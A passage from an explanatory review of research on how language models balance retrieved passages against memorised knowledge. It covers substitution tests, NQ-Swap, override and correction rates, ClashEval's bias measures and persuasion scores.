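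Oddly, the new model did better on altered passages than on original ones. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to recognise altered text. A name that doesn't belong in its sentence stands out, and a model that has seen 30,000 such passages could find the answer by looking for the name that doesn't fit. If so, the 84.9% partly measures skill at spotting substitutions, which wouldn't help with a real document.

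The two answers should differ when the passage has been altered, and for this model they were identical only 18.5% of the time. Getting this result required training on both the altered passages and the empty and random ones. Without the empty and random passages, the two answers were identical 92.5% of the time, and without the altered passages, 99.7%.

Even the best model did not keep the sources fully apart. If the memory answer really came from memory alone, its accuracy would be the same whatever passage came with the question. It wasn't:

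| Passage supplied | Accuracy of the "memory" answer |
|---|---|
| None | 31.1% |
| Random | 30.2% |
| Altered | 44.7% |
| Original | 74.9% |

The model could copy the answer from the original passage. The altered passage no longer contained the answer, but accuracy was still nearly 14 points higher than with no passage, presumably because the remaining details helped the model recall the missing name. The model mostly recalled answers from the training set. When the answer was not in the training set, accuracy rose only from 7.4% with no passage to 12.7% with an altered one.

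The passage's answer could also appear as the memory answer. When a passage credited psychoanalysis to Robert Remak instead of Sigmund Freud, the model named "Austrian neurologist Robert Remak" in both answers. In another case, the model gave the answer from memory, Johnny Depp, both times, although the passage had been changed to list Ben Savage. A model's label for the source of its answer is therefore weak evidence of where the answer came from.

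### When there are many passages

Real systems usually supply several passages, and Chen and colleagues found that memorization nearly disappears in that setting. They used Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5 reader that can combine up to 100 passages, and replaced the answer in all the passages. In each row below, the reader had the same number of passages in training and testing. The "other" column is the remainder after subtracting the two reported shares.

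| Passages | Passages include the answer | Original | Substitute | Other | *M<sub>R</sub>* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 10.1% | 61.1% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 2.7% | 53.1% | 44.2% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 86.8% | 1.1% | 50.4% | 48.5% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 2.4% | 64.5% | 33.1% | 3.6% |

On TriviaQA, the ratio fell from 34.8% with one passage to 8.5% with 100.

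This result fits the earlier finding about retriever quality, although Chen and colleagues present it as a departure from the 2021 results. The second column shows how often the retrieved passages contained the answer before any alteration. They contained it about half the time for a reader trained with one passage and nearly 90% of the time for a reader trained with 100, so the second reader learns that copying usually gives the right answer. Training seems to matter more than the number of passages in the test, because the reader trained with 100 passages had a ratio of only 1.5% when tested with a single altered passage.

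The results differ when the passages disagree. On average, about 17 of the 100 passages for a Natural Questions item mentioned the answer. When the researchers replaced the answer with a substitute in a random half of those, the model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On TriviaQA the figures were 59% and 15%. They conclude that models use memory to choose between conflicting passages.

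That is plausible, but the original answer had other advantages too. The altered passages contained random names that often made little sense, and the preference for the original answer weakened when the researchers used more realistic alternatives. The test also kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passages, so those passages were already known to produce the original answer.

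A model with a low ratio can still read carelessly. In another test, the researchers left the answer in place but changed the meaning of the sentence around it, so that "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" became "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East". The edited sentence no longer supported "1995" as the year the team last won its division. On questions where they could edit every sentence containing the answer, the 100-passage model still gave the original answer 71% of the time after negation and 87% after a change to the future tense. The answer was still in the text, so it could have come from the passages or from memory. But since this model rarely answered from memory in the substitution test, it was probably picking out a suitable date or name without taking in the rest of the sentence.

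### NQ-Swap

Corpus substitution on Natural Questions, known as NQ-Swap, has become a standard test. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) used it, scored by exact match, to test a method that makes models follow their passages more closely. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) uses it alongside the ordinary versions of Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and reports that NQ-Swap has about 4,000 items.

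In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four open chat models. They searched the first 256 tokens of each reply for the original and substitute answers, then labelled the reply "original only", "substitute only", "both", or "neither". The "both" label is useful because chat models may mention the two answers in one reply. The last column is calculated from their figures.

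| Model | Original only | Substitute only | Both or neither | *M<sub>R</sub>* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.7% | 49.4% | 16.9% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 36.7% | 16.8% | 56% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 32.8% | 52.6% | 14.6% | 38% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 42.2% | 45.8% | 12.0% | 48% |

These models had no special training on Natural Questions, yet they gave the original answer far more often than the readers that Chen and colleagues tested. They did so less often when given more evidence for the substitute. When Lou and colleagues raised the number of supporting contexts from one to eight, Llama's share of original answers fell from 33.7% to 17.1%, and its share of substitutes rose from 49.4% to 73.5%.

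Papers that report results on NQ-Swap don't always run the same test. In *FIDES*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used a version with 8,000 items and a prompt with two worked examples. They report that Qwen3-8B gave the passage's answer 75.4% of the time, about twice the 36.7% in the table. The labels can't account for the difference, since counting every "both or neither" reply as a substitute would raise the lower figure only to 53.5%. The choice of items and the wording of the prompt must explain much of it. The style of the passage also matters. *Memory vs. Context?* found that replacing a bare false statement with a fluent passage made all 31 of its models more likely to prefer the false answer.

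Yu and colleagues also tested the method from *Trusting Your Evidence*, which amplifies the difference that a passage makes to the probability of each next token. On LLaMA3-8B, it raised the share of answers that followed the altered passage from 70.2% to 81.6%, while overall exact match fell from 34.5% to 30.3%. These figures are hard to reconcile, so this may not be another case of reliance and accuracy moving in opposite directions. Their paper describes testing each item once with the passage and once without. If so, half of the answers had a passage, and 81.6% success on that half would put overall exact match at 40.8% or more.

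In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) also applied the procedure to SQuAD and TriviaQA, altering 99,094 passages, mainly to provide training data. They discarded 43% of the original questions, about two thirds of them because the software found no named entity in the passage that matched the answer. Substitution results therefore apply to questions about names, dates and numbers, and provide little evidence about questions that ask why something happened or how it works.

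An altered passage can pass automatic checks and still not make sense. Ju and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 altered SQuAD passages and found the new name present and the old one gone in all of them. But the program had also moved an actor's birthplace from Chicago to "Amritsar, Illinois" and renamed a baseball team the Amritsar White Sox. In another published example, from TriviaQA, the expected answer is now Sri Lanka, but the passage still names the Maldives. A model that answered "Maldives" would be reading the passage correctly, but the test would count its answer as memorised.

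### Replacing every name

All of these tests change one answer and leave the rest of the passage familiar. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced everything a model might recognise. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions on each. They then replaced the people, places, organisations, dates and numbers with invented ones in both the passages and the questions.

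Hand-checked rules kept the invented passages coherent. If a text reports fourteen casualties, with nine injured and five dead, the invented numbers must also add up, and events must stay in the same order. An AI agent drafted the material and 15 people reviewed it, correcting almost half of the question-answer pairs. Each passage has ten invented versions, so there are 12,000 invented questions to compare with 1,200 factual ones.

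The reasoning steps are the same in both versions, so a model that worked only from the text should do equally well on both. All nine models that Tighidet and colleagues tested did worse on the invented passages, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

The largest drop was 15.7 points, for a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on questions whose answers changed with the names and that required an inference other than arithmetic or working with dates. Across all reasoning questions with changing answers, the nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. They also lost 1.9 to 9.3 points on questions that only required finding a stated answer, although the drop was statistically significant for only six models.

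Few of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions about invented passages can be explained by memory of the real article. Tighidet and colleagues compared the wrong answers on invented passages with the true answers to the original questions. On the reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% matched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 325 of 3,000 such questions wrong, and only six or seven of those answers matched.

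So memory seems to help these models read, even when it doesn't supply the answer in place of the passage. A model that already connects Neil Armstrong with Apollo 11 has less to work out than one that must learn from the text which invented astronaut flew on which invented mission. The simple accuracy formula doesn't represent this effect separately, because it treats passage and memory as alternatives. Familiarity instead raises *g*, the chance that the model extracts the right answer from a correct passage. The *DisentQA* results suggest that passages also help memory, since details in a passage improved the answers labelled as memory.

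However, the low rate of memorised answers in *MemoReason* is not comparable with a memorization ratio. Longpre and colleagues did not change the question, so a model asked about the First World War could still recall Germany. In *MemoReason*, the question is about an invented subject, and nothing in it prompts the model to recall the real one. A model could therefore answer the factual version entirely from memory and still never give that answer when the names are invented.

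On questions whose answers stay the same after the replacement, the changes in the nine models' reasoning results ranged from a 6.0-point drop to a 1.5-point gain, and only three models dropped significantly. If familiar names only made the whole passage easier to read, results on these questions should have dropped about as much as on the others. Recognising or recalling the answer itself probably accounts for part of the advantage of familiar names, though the comparison is rough because the two groups contain different questions.

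Longer reasoning did not close the gap in accuracy between factual and invented questions. The version of OLMo-3-7B trained to reason step by step was more accurate than the ordinary version by 15.0 points on factual reasoning questions and 12.6 points on invented ones.

Tighidet and colleagues also varied the share of entities they replaced with invented ones. Accuracy fell as this share rose towards half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. They attribute the dip to conflicts between a model's memory of the remaining real entities and the facts given about them in the altered text.

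## Comparing answers with and without the passage, question by question

Average scores with and without a passage don't show how many answers the passage changed. In *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3-8B answered 70.8% of a set of TriviaQA questions correctly with no passage, and 35.8% with passages in which a language model had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Llama-3-8B must have lost at least 35.0 of its 70.8 points, or 49% of the answers it had right. The loss could be anywhere up to 64.2 points, or 91%, which would happen if the false passages had somehow led it to the right answer on every question it had missed.

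To find the actual figure, researchers can ask the model each question without a passage, ask it again with one, and count how many answers changed and how many stayed the same.

### Three rates from the same 600 questions

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly closed-book. An experimenter then asks those 600 again, each with a passage that states a false answer. The model keeps its original answer on 240 questions, takes the passage's answer on 300 and says something else on 60. These counts give three different rates:

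| Rate | Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-following rate | 300 / 600 | 50% | How often the model adopts the passage's answer |
| Override rate | (300 + 60) / 600 | 60% | How often the model loses a correct answer once it has the passage |
| Memorization ratio, by analogy | 240 / (240 + 300) | 44% | How often the model gives the original answer, when it gives one of the two |

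The last rate is only an analogy, because Longpre and colleagues' test doesn't select questions by the closed-book answer.

Refusals can raise the override rate far above the context-following rate. The model in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) scored 83.7% closed-book. When told to answer only from the supplied passages and given true but off-topic ones, it refused in all 147 runs. It therefore gave none of the answers it knew, although the passages offered no competing answers. Even with ordinary retrieved passages, it scored about six points lower than closed-book. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered the San Francisco 49ers without a passage but said "Not enough information" with one.

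The choice of denominator can matter more than the count. *RAGFlip* (2026) compares a system's answers before and after a change of retriever. With one new retriever, 143 HotpotQA questions lost the relevant passage that the old retriever had found, and 24 correct answers became wrong. That is 0.37% of the 6,484 questions for which the old retriever had found a relevant passage, and 16.8% of the 143. But the system had already answered the other 119 incorrectly, so it lost all 24 correct answers it could have lost. An override rate uses this last denominator. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) points out that its own result, a drop of 0.068 in F1, is a change in an average score and can't be compared with an override rate.

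An override rate covers only what the model already knew. The correction rate is the share of wrong closed-book answers that become right once the model has a passage. If *k* is closed-book accuracy, *o* the override rate and *s* the correction rate, adding passages changes accuracy by

$$(1-k)s - ko$$

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) calculates this for a model with 7 billion parameters that answered 18.5% of the questions correctly without passages. Adding retrieved passages corrected 8.0% of its wrong answers but made 51.2% of its right answers wrong. The corrections raised accuracy by about 6.5 points (0.815 × 8.0) and the new errors lowered it by about 9.5 (0.185 × 51.2), for a net loss of 3.0 points.

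### Clean passages as the baseline

Adding any passage, even a true one, can change an answer. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) measured this with 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 49. Each model then retried the questions it had answered correctly, this time with three passages. The clean passages came from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote the false ones to contradict the right answer. One model said the human brain has about 86 billion neurons when it answered from memory, and 97 billion when given the false passages.

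The table gives the override rates. The counts in brackets are calculated from the rates, and Llama's rates fit 48 questions better than 49.

| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 37.8% (28 of 74) | 41.7% (20 of 48) |
| Two clean, one false | 41.9% (31) | 47.9% (23) |
| One clean, two false | 45.9% (34) | 58.3% (28) |
| Three false | 56.8% (42) | 56.3% (27) |

False information explains only part of the 56.8%. GPT-4o lost 28 correct answers even with clean passages, and the false passages raised that number by 14, or 19% of the questions. Of the 46 questions it still answered correctly with clean passages, it lost at least 14, or 30%, when the passages were false.

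Yigit-Sert suggests that the clean passages were noisy or incomplete. A program found them by searching for the question together with its answer, then cut each to its first three or four sentences, which may have left the answer out. The prompts also differed. The closed-book prompt asked for the model's own knowledge, while the clean-passage prompt asked it to use the passages and answer in one sentence if possible. The false-passage condition used the same prompt as the clean one, so the change in prompt could affect comparisons with the closed-book answers but not the comparison between clean and false passages.

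With 74 questions, the margin of error on each of GPT-4o's rates is about 11 points either way. Yigit-Sert tested all 100 questions and found that accuracy differed significantly across the four conditions for both models, so the passages did affect accuracy. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and Llama's rate is slightly lower with three false passages than with two because of a single question.

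Other tests give very different baselines, so a baseline from one test can't safely be applied to another. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) found that, on scientific questions that required several facts, models lost an average of 6.7% of their correct closed-book answers when they used retrieval. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, the model with 7 billion parameters lost 41.6% even when it had the gold passage, and one with 1.5 billion lost 57.0%. Those figures use exact match, so a correct answer could count as lost if the passage changed only its wording.

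Models usually generate text partly at random, so some answers would change between runs even without a passage. This inflates override rates, because the known questions are selected for correct answers, so accuracy on them starts at 100% and can only fall. A second closed-book run would measure the size of this effect. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), in which models judge whether research ideas are new, uses a stricter remedy, examining only the verdicts that were right in all three runs without retrieved papers and wrong in all three runs with them. *RAGFlip* used control samples of questions, in which between 1.3% and 7.2% of answers also got worse.

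### Irrelevant passages and lucky guesses

Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, used irrelevant passages as well as false ones. They tested six models on the industry, founding year, headquarters and key people of 2,135 public companies, with four options per question. A false passage was the Wikipedia introduction of another company with the name changed, so that Apple became a pharmaceutical company based in New Brunswick, New Jersey. The irrelevant passage was the same text with its original name, Johnson & Johnson. (One part of their appendix describes the false passages differently, as the company's own introduction with one fact changed.)

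They call the override rate the misleading rate when the passages are false and the distraction rate when the passages are irrelevant. They grouped the stock markets by the model's closed-book accuracy, so each cell below gives the range across those groups.

| Model and question | Closed-book accuracy | Misleading rate | Distraction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, industry | 80–99% | 53–67% | 0–4% |
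| GPT-5, founding year | 93–100% | 59–68% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, industry | 77–96% | 86–95% | 14–35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, founding year | 40–76% | 76–87% | 64–80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, industry | 65–89% | 80–94% | 27–57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, founding year | 24–35% | 52–81% | 39–76% |

Of the questions GPT-5 answered correctly without a passage, it got almost none wrong when given a passage about another company, but more than half wrong when the same kind of text named the company in question. This is strong evidence that it was reading the passage and attributing the facts to that company. Claude Sonnet 4's misleading rate on founding years is higher than GPT-5's, but most of the loss also occurred with irrelevant text, so the rate is much weaker evidence that the model believed the false claims. The irrelevant text isn't entirely neutral, since it describes the company behind one of the wrong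 options.

Llama's figures for founding years may be almost meaningless, because it scored between 24% and 35% on questions with four options, where guessing scores 25%. If it scores 30%, the correction for guessing implies that it knows about 7% of the answers and gets another 23% by luck. If it guessed again on those lucky answers, it would miss three quarters of them and so lose 58% of its correct answers without reading anything. Havaldar and Santus found about the same loss with irrelevant passages. An override rate is informative only if the closed-book score is well above chance or repeated closed-book runs are used to filter out the guesses.

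Havaldar and Santus also define a correction rate, but for true passages they report accuracy instead. Their accuracy figures leave out questions whose answer isn't in the company's introduction, including 61% of those about founding years and 86% of those about key people. The closed-book figures cover all the questions, so readers can't subtract one from the other to get the correction rate.

### Scoring both directions

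A model that ignored every passage would have an override rate of zero, and it would also never correct a mistake. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, therefore tested models both on questions where only their memory was right and on questions where only the passage was right. They define two error rates:

- Context bias is the probability of a wrong answer when the passage is wrong and the closed-book answer was right.
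- Prior bias is the probability of a wrong answer when the passage is right and the closed-book answer was wrong.

The 1,294 questions cover drug doses, sports records, recent news, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. Each passage came in its original form and in several altered versions, with changes that ranged from subtle to absurd. Altered numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times as much. The name Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

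| Model | Only memory right: gives memory's answer | Only memory right: gives passage's answer | Only memory right: gives neither | Only passage right: gives passage's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
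| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

All of these models are from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o and Claude Opus used correct passages equally well, but GPT-4o followed false ones about twice as often. Llama 3 followed false passages less often than GPT-4o but had a higher override rate (79.2% vs. 67.3%), because it often gave an answer that matched neither the passage nor its answer from memory. Each model's rates were also calculated on a different set of questions. Without the passage, GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly and Llama 3 answered 22.8%, so the ones Llama 3 got right were probably easier on average.

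Another table in *ClashEval* gives GPT-4o a context bias of 30.4%, exactly half of 60.8%. The other models' figures are also halved, apart from rounding, as are the figures for prior bias. The denominator in that table probably includes both kinds of question, weighted equally, although the written definition restricts it to one. The halved figures can still be used to rank the six models, but comparing the 30.4% with an override rate from another paper would understate by half how often GPT-4o gave up its own answer for the passage's.

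A model that rejects the passage's answer isn't necessarily answering from memory, either. Without a passage, GPT-4o said that a man called Ivan Rybovalov was born in Kharkiv, but the right answer is Simferopol. When the passage said "Simpsonsopolis", GPT-4o answered Simferopol, presumably because the joke name and the surrounding text helped it recall the real one.

### Four groups of questions

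Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, extend this approach to about 69,000 question-passage pairs for each of four models. They ask for a short answer without the passage and then with it, and sort every pair by which of the two answers is right. Let *C*<sub>10</sub> be the group in which only the closed-book answer is right, and *C*<sub>01</sub> the group in which only the answer given with the passage is right. A method for combining the two sources then gets two scores:

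$$\text{KF} = \frac{\text{right answers in } C_{10}}{|C_{10}|} \qquad \text{CF} = \frac{\text{right answers in } C_{01}}{|C_{01}|}$$

Knowledge faithfulness (KF) is high for a method that keeps good answers from memory when the passage is misleading. Context faithfulness (CF) is high for a method that uses the passage when memory fails. Zhu and colleagues average the two into a macro faithfulness score. The table shows how the pairs divide for Llama-3.1-8B on four of the five datasets, along with the model's accuracy on the test questions. ConflictQA and ConflictBank were built to contain knowledge conflicts.

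| Dataset | Both right | Only closed-book right | Only with passage right | Neither right | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 39.0% | 32.7% | 10.3% | 18.0% | 80.8% | 57.1% |
| Natural Questions | 19.4% | 15.5% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 41.3% | 46.7% |
| ConflictQA | 11.7% | 8.6% | 31.8% | 48.0% | 22.7% | 46.8% |
| ConflictBank | 7.7% | 14.1% | 59.3% | 19.0% | 23.5% | 69.4% |

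With the same model and prompt, adding the passage lowers accuracy by 24 points on TriviaQA and raises it by 46 on ConflictBank. The two middle groups account for nearly all of both changes. On TriviaQA, the passage turns 32.7% of answers from right to wrong and 10.3% from wrong to right, a net loss of 22 points. On ConflictBank, the figures are 14.1% and 59.3%, a net gain of 45. The accuracy figures therefore mostly reflect what the model already knew and how many of the passages were misleading. The override rate is higher on ConflictBank, even though the passages raised accuracy there, at 65% (14.1 out of 21.8) compared with 46% on TriviaQA (32.7 out of 71.7).

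Closed-book answering scores 100% on KF in every dataset, and plain retrieval scores 100% on CF. Both scores follow from the grouping, because Zhu and colleagues used these same two kinds of answer to define KF and CF. Closed-book answers should also score zero on CF, and answers with the passage should score zero on KF, so both averages should be 50%. On ConflictBank they are 50.3% and 50.9%. On TriviaQA they are 58.3% and 52.1%, probably because the final scoring was a little more lenient than the scoring that sorted the pairs. A fresh run would not explain the higher averages, because it would have lost some correct answers as well as gained some, and the 100% scores show that none were lost. An average near 50% is therefore the floor for a method that always trusts one source.

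The TriviaQA scores are also less precise than one would expect from the 69,000 pairs. Only 240 of the test questions come from TriviaQA, and the published percentages are consistent with a *C*<sub>01</sub> group of 24 questions, in which one question would change CF by about 4 points.

Zhu and colleagues' own method, SABER, trains two small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether each answer is right, then picks the one more likely to be right. With Llama-3.1-8B on ConflictBank, it reached 97.0% on CF, 88.1% on KF and 80.2% accuracy. The highest possible accuracy was 81.0%, because neither answer was right for 19.0% of the pairs. In a separate test, leaving ConflictBank out of the classifiers' training lowered accuracy on that dataset from 79.7% to 54.3% and the average of CF and KF from 88.5% to 65.3%. Much of the method's success on ConflictBank evidently came from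 learning what its misleading passages look like. On TriviaQA, leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points.

The average of CF and KF gives equal weight to the two kinds of conflict, however common each is, so a model that always trusts the passage gains no advantage when most passages in a dataset are correct. For the same reason, the average doesn't predict accuracy in use, where one kind of conflict may be far more common. It also excludes the questions on which neither answer is right, which make up almost half of ConflictQA.

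### Confidence in the closed-book answer

An override rate counts every known answer equally, although a model may be certain of one and barely prefer another. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability per token of the closed-book answer, sorted the questions into ten confidence bands, and plotted how often the model gave the passage's answer in each. In all six subject areas, models followed the passage less often when they had been more confident without it. The slopes ranged from about −0.1 to −0.45. At the steepest slope, a 10-point rise in confidence went with a 4.5-point fall in how often the model gave the passage's answer. Models also followed a passage less often the further its answer was from the truth.

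These results suggest a simple rule, which Wu and colleagues tried. The rule is to use the closed-book answer if the model assigned it a higher probability than its answer with the passage, and otherwise to use the answer with the passage. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on questions where exactly one source was right from 61.5% to 69.3%. Answers given with a passage nearly always have high probabilities, so comparing raw probabilities favours the passage. When Wu and colleagues compared percentiles instead, accuracy reached 75.4%. Context bias fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, and prior bias rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. When these figures are doubled to undo the halving, they show that GPT-4o went from following 61% of false passages to 21%, and kept 17% of its own errors, up from 4%.

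Zhu and colleagues tested the raw version of the rule for comparison. With Llama-3.1-8B on ConflictBank, it raised KF from 1.7% with plain retrieval to 36.4% and lowered CF from 100% to 92.3%. Overall accuracy rose only from 69.4% to 69.6%, because questions where only the passage helped were about four times as common as questions where only memory helped.

### Persuasive passages and susceptible subjects

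All the rates so far count changed answers and summarise a whole dataset. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted a score for a single passage and for a single subject, so they measured changes in the probabilities of all possible answers. The persuasion score of a passage *c* for a question *q* is

$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

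The sum runs over the possible answers *a*. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero if the passage changes nothing. The susceptibility score of a question about a particular subject is the average persuasion score over passages, weighted by how likely each passage is:

$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c, q)$$

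Formally, *p*(*a* | *q*) is the model's average over all the passages, so it need not match what the model would answer closed-book.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Slovenia and can answer only Ljubljana or Oz. It gives Ljubljana a probability of 30% after reading a passage that says Oz, and 90% after reading one that says Ljubljana. The two passages are equally likely, so the average is 60%. With natural logarithms, the false passage scores 0.3 log(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.4) = 0.18, and the true one scores 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) = 0.23. Susceptibility is the mean of these scores, 0.21.

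The true passage gets the higher score although it only strengthens the answer the model already preferred. An override rate would miss that influence. The persuasion score doesn't show which way a passage pushed the model, but Liu and colleagues' contextual log-likelihood gain does. It is the logarithm of the right answer's probability with the passage minus the logarithm of its probability without the passage. If the model were 60% sure of Ljubljana without a passage, the false passage would score −0.69 and the true one +0.41.

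Du and colleagues computed their scores for six open Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 122 kinds of fact, such as capitals and official languages, and for each kind 50 real subjects, 50 invented ones and 600 short statements as passages. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, susceptibility was significantly lower for real subjects than for invented ones in 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and in 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model showed none. Susceptibility also fell as a subject and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23.

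They then compared susceptibility with a memorization ratio calculated for each subject. Subjects with high ratios had low susceptibility, as expected, because the model's answers about them rarely changed. Subjects with low ratios could have high or low susceptibility. The ratio counts every changed answer equally, whether the model was nearly undecided and switched after a small shift in probability or was certain and needed a large one.

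The persuasion score agreed less well with the models' actual answers. With open questions, passages that got the model to adopt their answer had significantly higher scores than those that didn't for 59% of the kinds of fact. With yes/no questions, this was true for only 34%. This may be partly because Du and colleagues looked only at next-token probabilities, to save computation. If the passage's answer and the remembered one begin with the same token, as the names of two people called John would, a complete change of answer might barely affect the score.

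## How the design of a test changes the reliance it reports

Published results on reliance differ widely. On substituted passages, one of Longpre and colleagues' readers kept the original answer up to 75% of the time, while Chen and colleagues' 50-passage reader did so about 1% of the time.

Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that many such disagreements disappear when the experiments are separated by the situation in which they put the model. (The paper says Longpre and colleagues found that models ignore the document about 47% of the time, but their original paper doesn't report that figure.) How researchers write the passages, order them and word the questions can make the same model appear to rely more on memory or more on the passage.

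### Swapped names and fluent passages

A passage with one name swapped often still points to the original answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." To find out whether coherent text would be more persuasive, they built a different kind of test:

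1. Ask the model a question closed-book, and have it write a short background text that supports its answer.
2. Choose a different answer, and have ChatGPT write a passage that supports it.
3. Use another model to check that each text really supports its answer.
4. Show the model its own background text and ask the question again. Drop the question if the answer changes.

The last step removes answers that the model changes easily. On PopQA, 2.3% to 16.6% of answers changed, depending on the model. Of the dataset's 14,267 questions, 3,787 to 9,544 passed all the checks.

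Xie and colleagues had eight models choose between the answer from memory, a conflicting answer given in the passage, and "uncertain". When they created the conflict by the earlier method of swapping names, the models often answered from memory, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2. When they instead supplied two generated passages supporting the conflicting answer and none supporting the answer from memory, the memorization ratio on PopQA was between 1.7% and 15.8%. They read 50 cases where models still answered from memory, and in 34 of them the passage was ambiguous or contradicted common sense, or the question itself hinted at the answer.

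The models were the same, so the passages must explain much of the difference. But the generated passages differed in more than coherence, because they could add supporting detail that a swapped name does not. One said that Néma, a town in Mauritania, was the capital of the Kingdom of France, cited a government website and placed the royal palace in the town. Some were also true, because Xie and colleagues kept questions that a model had answered wrongly and used the right answer as the alternative. Before the filtering, ChatGPT had got about as many PopQA questions wrong as right, so part of its compliance was probably acceptance of corrections.

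In *Memory vs. Context?*, replacing a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the share of answers matching the falsehood by 1 to 57 points across the 31 models, with a median of 19. Length and repetition may explain some of this increase. In Pythia-2.8B, putting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share from 29% to 93%. Stating the falsehood twice raised the share to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model. In other model families, the plant paragraph often lowered the share, by up to 39 points. A fair test of coherence would therefore compare passages of the same length that state the false answer equally often.

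### When passages disagree

Models looked much less compliant when Xie and colleagues supplied evidence for both answers. The table gives the memorization ratio on PopQA for five of the models. The first row, added for comparison, gives the expected score for a model with no memory that picks one of the passages at random.

| Model | None of 2 passages supports memory | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
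|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of passage | 0% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 91.0% |
| PaLM2 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 69.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6% | 34.6% | 58.4% | 65.1% | 83.7% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% | 75.7% | 87.7% |

Xie and colleagues describe the jump from the first column to the later ones as a strong confirmation bias. Most of that jump would occur without any bias, since the random chooser goes from 0% to 50% when one passage supports each answer. The eight models ranged from 43.0% to 65.4% with one passage on each side, and two were below 50%. All eight were above 50% when each side had two passages. The models do prefer memory, but less strongly than the comparison with the first column suggests.

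A test with very short evidence better supports the claim that models are biased toward remembered answers. With a full passage on each side, ChatGPT chose the new answer 56.7% of the time. When Xie and colleagues cut the passage for the new answer down to the answer itself, that share fell to 18.8%. Cutting the passage for the remembered answer in the same way barely changed how often ChatGPT chose that answer (43.9%, up from 42.7%). ChatGPT evidently needed a supporting argument to accept the new answer but not to keep the remembered one.

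The order of the passages also affected the results. Llama2-7B had a memorization ratio of 33.3% when the passage that agreed with its memory came first, and 82.8% when it came last. GPT-4's ratio barely changed, from 60.9% to 62.7%. A study that used only one order could therefore have found Llama2-7B either much less or much more likely than GPT-4 to keep its memorized answer, depending on the order it used.

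### Answering before reading

A model may also defend an answer more when it has already given it. Jeripity Venkata tested this on 450 PopQA questions with five models released in 2024 or later. The false evidence was a single sentence, such as "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter". The model saw this sentence in three ways: alone before the question, after a reminder of what it had answered closed-book, or in a second turn of a conversation in which it had already given that answer. (Another part of the paper tells models which source to trust, which changes the results more than anything else.)

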